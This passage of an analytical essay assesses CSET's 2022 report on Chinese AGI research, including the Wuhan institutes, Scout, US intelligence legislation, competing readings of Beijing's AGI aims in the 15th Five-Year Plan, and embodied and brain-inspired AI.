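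The best clue was the announcement of the platform. The platform's name contained 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for general AI and one of the authors' keywords, so an ordinary news alert could have caught it in May 2021. The Wuhan case therefore supports the simplest part of their proposal, having people read the Chinese news every day, much more than it supports the idea that paper counts reveal hidden programmes.

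Wuhan turned out to deserve attention. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) reported that the AI computing centre had quadrupled its capacity by September 2024, to 400 petaflops, or 400,000 trillion calculations a second. They expected the whole city's capacity to reach 75 times that in 2025. The Institute of Automation led one new AI institute there, with a planned staff of 200. Peking University led another, with BIGAI's Zhu Songchun as chief scientist.

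Zhu's Wuhan institute is developing a "large-scale social simulator". The software combines data on individuals, groups and public services to build a virtual society of millions of artificial agents. The agents then interact so that officials can see how a policy might turn out. A city could also use the simulator to predict the movement of crowds or monitor residents more closely. Its developers also want AI to learn from both the simulated society and the real one until the AI becomes general.

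The evidence for the computing centres and institutes is solid, but only the makers' own statements support the idea that a simulator of this kind leads to AGI. Hannas and colleagues also treat a funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations based on physical principles but does not mention Wuhan or governing society.

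### What happened to the watchboard?

In 2022 the watchboard was a pilot that still needed an owner and steady funding. That October, OODA Loop's *CSET on China’s Advanced AI Research and the China AI “Watchboard” Pilot* repeated the authors' promise that it would "provide timely alerts". There is no public sign that the watchboard became a permanent service. CSET's 2023 study of Chinese papers used similar searches, but it was a one-time survey.

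Hannas kept asking for something larger. CSET had recommended a "National S&T Analysis Center" within the government in 2021, and in October 2023 he again proposed a national centre, this time outside the intelligence agencies. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he told a House panel that American efforts to monitor foreign science were "frankly pathetic". In the 2025 Wuhan study, Hannas and colleagues complained that America and its partners still had no dependable way to follow Chinese AI, and called their request for serious monitoring a "standing plea".

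CSET built a public service, the *Emerging Technology Observatory* (ETO), that does part of what the proposed watchboard would do. It started in 2022 and offers free tools for following research, patents, investment and AI laws around the world. The tool closest to the watchboard is Scout, which dates from September 2023 and covers Chinese writing on science and technology. According to ETO's *Documentation*, editors choose articles from thirteen sources, including the Institute of Automation's research news and the science ministry's newspaper. A language model drafts a summary of each article, one editor corrects it against the original and another checks it. Readers can have the summaries sent to them daily, weekly or monthly.

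Scout might well have picked up the Wuhan announcement, but it has no list of warning signs and no database linking people to organisations. Its makers advise against using it for quantitative analysis. It covers Chinese technology in general and leaves readers to decide what is alarming. In *Introducing Scout*, ETO said it built the tool because of the volume of Chinese material and the language barrier, and did not mention the watchboard. The credits name none of the 2022 report's four authors, so nothing shows that Scout grew out of their pilot.

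The US government may do much more in secret than it discloses, but its public steps since 2024 have mostly taken other approaches to the problem. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the July 2025 AI Action Plan asked federal bodies to assess what the most advanced foreign AI projects imply for national security. They could do that with secret sources, open ones or both.

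In December 2025, the intelligence sections of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* created a mission manager for China and required a strategy for sharing intelligence on emerging technologies. The act also required an intelligence estimate of Chinese biotechnology, but none of the section headings mentions an estimate of Chinese AI.

The compromise text of the same act came closer to CSET's proposal. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), it required the Pentagon to form a committee by April 2026 to study possible routes to AGI, including neuromorphic computing, and any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. The committee must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. However, its members are senior officers and officials with other jobs, and their report does not replace a team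 that reads Chinese sources every day.

Congress has made slow progress on open-source intelligence. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House wanted major reforms in the fiscal 2026 law, but the final version left them out. A House committee tried again in its 2027 bill, which would require the director of national intelligence to tell Congress how much the agencies spend on open-source work and how many people they assign to it.

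The Senate's version, described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would have the National Security Agency share threat information with American AI developers. That resembles the CSET report's aim of keeping companies better informed, but it concerns attacks on those companies more than the progress of their Chinese rivals. The bill would also set up a task force to provide "indications and warning" about China, but only of military aggression against Taiwan. Another section would repeal the law behind the intelligence agencies' Foreign Languages Program.

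## How was the report received, and how has its picture held up?

Few people reviewed *China's Advanced AI Research* directly. The fullest response in 2022 came from Daniel Pereira of OODA Loop, a trade publication on technology and security. He summarised the report, praised the watchboard and compared it to the dashboards companies use to track their performance. He also urged research organisations like CSET to work with businesses, because promising university projects often never leave the university. He accepted the findings without asking whether the thirty entries really showed work on general AI.

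Since then, the authors have used the report more than anyone else. In January 2025 they cited it as their source for calling general AI China's "state-sponsored goal". They treated this as a premise, though in 2022 they had concluded it from one mention in the 2017 plan, scientists' speeches and the founding of a few institutes.

These ideas reached a wider public in July 2025, when The Washington Times (2025) interviewed Hannas about China's plans to merge people with machines. Fox News repeated the story. Hannas said that nobody would get human-equivalent AI "just by increasing the parameters" of a model, and that AI would eventually need a body. He still held the 2022 report's view that AI need not match people to be dangerous, and pointed out that a cockroach can do a lot that he can't, with far fewer neurons.

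### A spending estimate

Hannas also estimated that 30 to 40 percent of Chinese government spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large models. He based the estimate on the number of funding items in government documents he had collected with AI funding plans for 2024 and 2025. He told The Washington Times that nobody knows the exact figures.

A field's share of projects is a poor guide to its share of spending. Suppose a ministry lists six computing projects at $50 million each and four brain projects at $1 million each. The brain projects make up 40 percent of the list but only a little more than 1 percent of the spending. A count could also understate brain research's share, since a few grants can be very large. Two of the 120 brain-science grants that CSET compiled in 2020 accounted for nearly half the money.

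The estimate also leaves out what companies spend. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Even if Hannas is right about the government's budgets, the alternatives could be a small part of China's total work on AGI.

### The case against a "monoculture"

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues described three routes to general AI and called for monitoring them. By January 2025 they were also warning that the United States might be on the wrong route. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argued that Western companies had committed so heavily to these models that they would have few alternatives if progress stopped. They called this a "monoculture" and recommended that the US government support other approaches. They wrote that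 China was investing in several and might repeat its success with solar panels, where early state support helped it dominate the world market.

The comparison with solar panels is loose because solar panels already worked when China decided to lead the industry, and the task was to make them better and cheaper. Nobody has shown that a brain-inspired system can become general, so the money might be wasted.

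To find out what Chinese researchers thought of large language models, the team searched for papers from 2021 onward that dealt with both these models and general AI. They found 78 and rejected 15 as off topic. An expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 on obstacles between large language models and general AI. Zhu Songchun, who founded BIGAI in the belief that such models are a dead end, is an author of six of the 24. Several others propose ways to improve the models, such as adapting them to new tasks with fewer resources, which suggests that the researchers expect to keep using them.

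Many of the scientists Hannas and colleagues quote also wanted to add to large models, not abandon them. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, thought that scaling "still has a long way to go" but that human-level AI would have to be embodied. Zhu was harsher, likening China's achievements in large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

The team's own argument was mostly about reasoning. Hannas and colleagues saw no theoretical basis for developers' hope that the ability to reason will emerge as large language models get better at predicting text. They argued that such a model has no explicit mechanism for drawing inferences or for separating facts from plausible inventions, and that its enormous memory of text can hide this. For example, a model trained on thousands of logic puzzles might solve a familiar one by matching the pattern,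 then fail when someone changes a detail. Developers had found that models do better when they write out their intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. The team thought this probably explained the gains of o1, OpenAI's new model, but considered it a patch on a system that still had no "reasoning engine".

### Zhu's AI with values

Zhu's alternative is a general AI that can handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance, and can set its own tasks. It must also be driven by values, whereas today's large models are driven by data. A household robot that learned to tidy by imitating thousands of examples would put the toys in the box because the examples show that. A robot of Zhu's kind would value the safety and comfort of the people in the house, so it might notice water on the stairs and wipe it up without instructions.

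Hannas and colleagues see three advantages in giving an AI values. Values would give it a reason to explore and learn. They would also make it safer, because good behaviour would come from inside the system rather than from developers correcting one bad answer after another. And they would reassure China's leaders, who could have an advanced AI that upheld the Party's ideology. This political advantage is the CSET team's interpretation, since in the passages they quote, Zhu speaks of human values, the national economy and people's livelihoods.

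The proposal doesn't solve the hardest part of AI safety, which is putting the right values into a machine and checking that it has acquired them. The team doubts that developers can do this with large language models, and cites a study in which a model made different ethical choices when given the same dilemma in different languages. But the team gives no test results suggesting that Zhu's system would be more consistent. BIGAI's test scores an AI on five kinds of value, from elementary self-interest to the values of a group, but a system could presumably learn to pass it without holding any of them.

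### Robots as a path to AGI

In December, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, described a nationwide move toward embodied AI and called it a path to AGI, the term they had rejected in 2022. They reason that language models learn from descriptions of the world, which are second-hand and often wrong, while robots can learn from the world directly. A model can learn from text that glasses are fragile, but a robot that drops one also has the sound, the mess and the owner's reaction to learn from. Robots could then share what they learn with each other.

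China's standards library published a guide to grading embodied intelligence in October 2024, with AGI as the final grade. In February 2025, Beijing's city government announced plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan. In the guide, robots are a step toward AGI, while the city's plan sets ordinary industrial targets. Most of the policies in the team's timeline combine the two aims or mention only industry.

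Much of the training happens in simulation, where a robot can fall repeatedly without breaking. A centre in Shanghai has a simulator that can train a hundred kinds of robot with the same code. But a simulator never reproduces friction, soft materials or worn parts exactly, so skills that work there may fail on a factory floor. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well Chinese engineers have solved this problem. They also concede that embodiment won't automatically lead to AGI and that much of the research may just produce better robots.

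*Embodied AI*, a study by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) for the German research institute MERICS, found that China made about 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, some 12,800 machines. So far, though, the robots' abilities are modest. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, said that humanoid robots in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. The robots shown dancing and kickboxing in videos are mostly following a program or a human operator.

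The robot route isn't really an alternative to large models either. In 2023 China's industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on such models. Pu Muming, the neuroscientist behind several brain-inspired entries on the 2022 seed list, now says that a large language model "can serve as the brain of the robot".

### Does Beijing want AGI?

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation brief, makes the strongest case for the claim in its title. Johnson calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party and argues that applications and frontier research support each other, because useful products bring in money and public support, and advanced research frees China from foreign technology.

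Johnson's best evidence is what local governments have done. Beijing's city government helped set up BIGAI in 2020 and issued measures to promote general AI in 2023. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai set out an AGI programme in April 2025 that covered embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. But Anhui and Inner Mongolia also held contests for general AI "innovation applications", which sound more like a search for useful products than for a human-level mind.

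His evidence about the central government is thinner. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to seek breakthroughs at AI's frontiers, and Johnson says this "presupposed AGI ambitions" although Xi did not use the term. Johnson also cites a 2025 ministry meeting that discussed "general large models", but the officials were contrasting these with models for particular industries. "General" here means general-purpose, which describes products that companies already sell.

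The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) takes the opposite view. It reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and think today's methods probably won't be enough to reach it. CSET had found similar doubts among scientists but took them as a sign that China was pursuing AGI by other routes, while The Wire China takes them as a reason Beijing isn't racing. The doubts fit both readings, so the argument has to depend on what the government funds and orders.

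Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. They have partly been forced into this, because American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips and Chinese companies have far less capital than American ones. America's four largest cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chang and colleagues at MERICS also treat embodied AI mainly as industrial policy, and list AGI only as something embodied AI might "possibly" achieve. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) give robots a larger role in *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They think Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from machines that act on their own in the physical world, though a country could dominate in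 that way without building AGI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, is better evidence than any of these interpretations. One sentence, quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, calls for the country to encourage several kinds of AI and to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Under the forum post, one commenter objected that the Chinese term may mean only general-purpose AI. Another reply was that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 AI plan because it usually affects which provincial leaders get promoted.

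The general-purpose reading is less convincing here than for Alibaba's 2021 announcement, because China already had many general-purpose models by 2026, and a government has little need to explore paths to something its companies already sell. So the sentence probably refers to a research goal. But it doesn't show whether Beijing wants several paths, because the Chinese word for "path" is the same in the singular and the plural.

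Other parts of the plan concern the three routes. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is the clearest official support yet for what Hannas and colleagues said in 2022, although it comes at the end of an item mostly about brain research and disease. The plan lists embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future, beside hydrogen, nuclear fusion and 6G. The goals for robots are better models, better parts and commercial products. The uses listed for interfaces are diagnosing and treating brain disease, rehabilitation and health monitoring, but not enhancing healthy minds.

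This plan is hard to reconcile with Chan's flat denial. It is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's claim of top priority, since it gives general AI only part of one sentence and a clause about brains. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, fits the plan better. It finds AGI "moving up the priority list" in Beijing but says that it isn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. CNAS also disputes that whoever builds AGI first would automatically dominate, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. This weakens the first-mover argument for treating any Chinese progress as an emergency.

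### The companies missing from the list

Of the three routes, large models have produced China's most visible successes. DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, was the first Chinese model that many people saw as a serious rival to the best American ones. In April 2026 Chan estimated that the top Chinese models were several months or more behind. They still trailed in late 2026, but the best models that anyone could download and run were Chinese.

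Chan's main examples of Chinese model developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the new name of Tang Jie's company Zhipu. Of these, only Alibaba was on the 2022 seed list. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet, but Zhipu had been founded in 2019. The list also omitted ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and now a major model developer, although it was already one of China's largest technology companies.

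Tracking people, as the authors planned, might have caught some of this. Tang was a leading figure at the Beijing Academy of AI, which was on the list of institutions. In 2021 he published a paper on controlling the output of language models with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot. An analyst who followed Tang and his co-authors would have found two of the four companies early. The list could not do that, and it needed frequent updates because a new company could reach the front of the field in two years.

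These companies' best-known innovations are also refinements of the mainstream method. A standard language model compares each piece of text with all the pieces before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" picks out the earlier pieces that matter most and skips the rest. The chip shortage gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to save computing power, and most responded by making large models more efficient, while far fewer looked to the brain for a different method.

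### Reasoning without a "reasoning engine"

The doubts of January 2025 have not held up well. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. There was no known solution for the systems to recall, and both proofs come in versions that the program Lean can check step by step, so a plausible argument with a gap would have failed.

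The ARC-AGI-3 test is closer to what the 2022 report meant by general AI. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

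A defender of the CSET team could reply that these systems do much more than predict text. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also give models tools, such as programs that run code or check proofs. Astra's two scores suggest how much the setup around a model can matter. Hannas and colleagues had described reinforcement learning as modelled on the brain and written that a language model with specialised add-ons would be more brain-like.

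This reply works as a defense of Hannas's July 2025 claim that more parameters alone would not be enough, but not of the larger argument. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train o1, which the team dismissed as a patch. American companies then improved on that approach without giving up large language models, so the "monoculture" was more varied than the word suggests.

The team's later argument about robots is still unsettled, because neither a proof nor a computer game tests whether AI needs a body to deal with the physical world.

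### Brain-inspired chips and implants

Brain-inspired AI has made progress too, but increasingly by borrowing from large models. In September 2025 the Institute of Automation presented SpikingBrain, a language model that works as a spiking network. The developers made the smaller of its two versions by converting one of Alibaba's ordinary models and training it further. They reported that it performed about as well as comparable models and was much faster on very long texts, which is a useful gain in efficiency but not a new kind of intelligence.

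Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, the successor to Darwin Mouse, followed the same pattern. The university announced in August 2025 that it had more than two billion artificial neurons, about seventeen times as many as Darwin Mouse, and could run a DeepSeek model. Its size is weak evidence of how well it thinks. It had somewhat over 100 billion connections, or about fifty per neuron, while a neuron in a real brain typically has thousands.

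Progress in brain-computer interfaces has been medical. In June 2025 Pu's centre in Shanghai announced that a man who had lost all four limbs could play chess and racing games on a computer through an implant. The implant reads signals for intended movement and turns them into commands, which could give many disabled people much more independence but does not make anyone more intelligent. The merger of human and machine thinking that Hannas described to The Washington Times would also need a device that could send complex information into the brain in a form the brain can understand.
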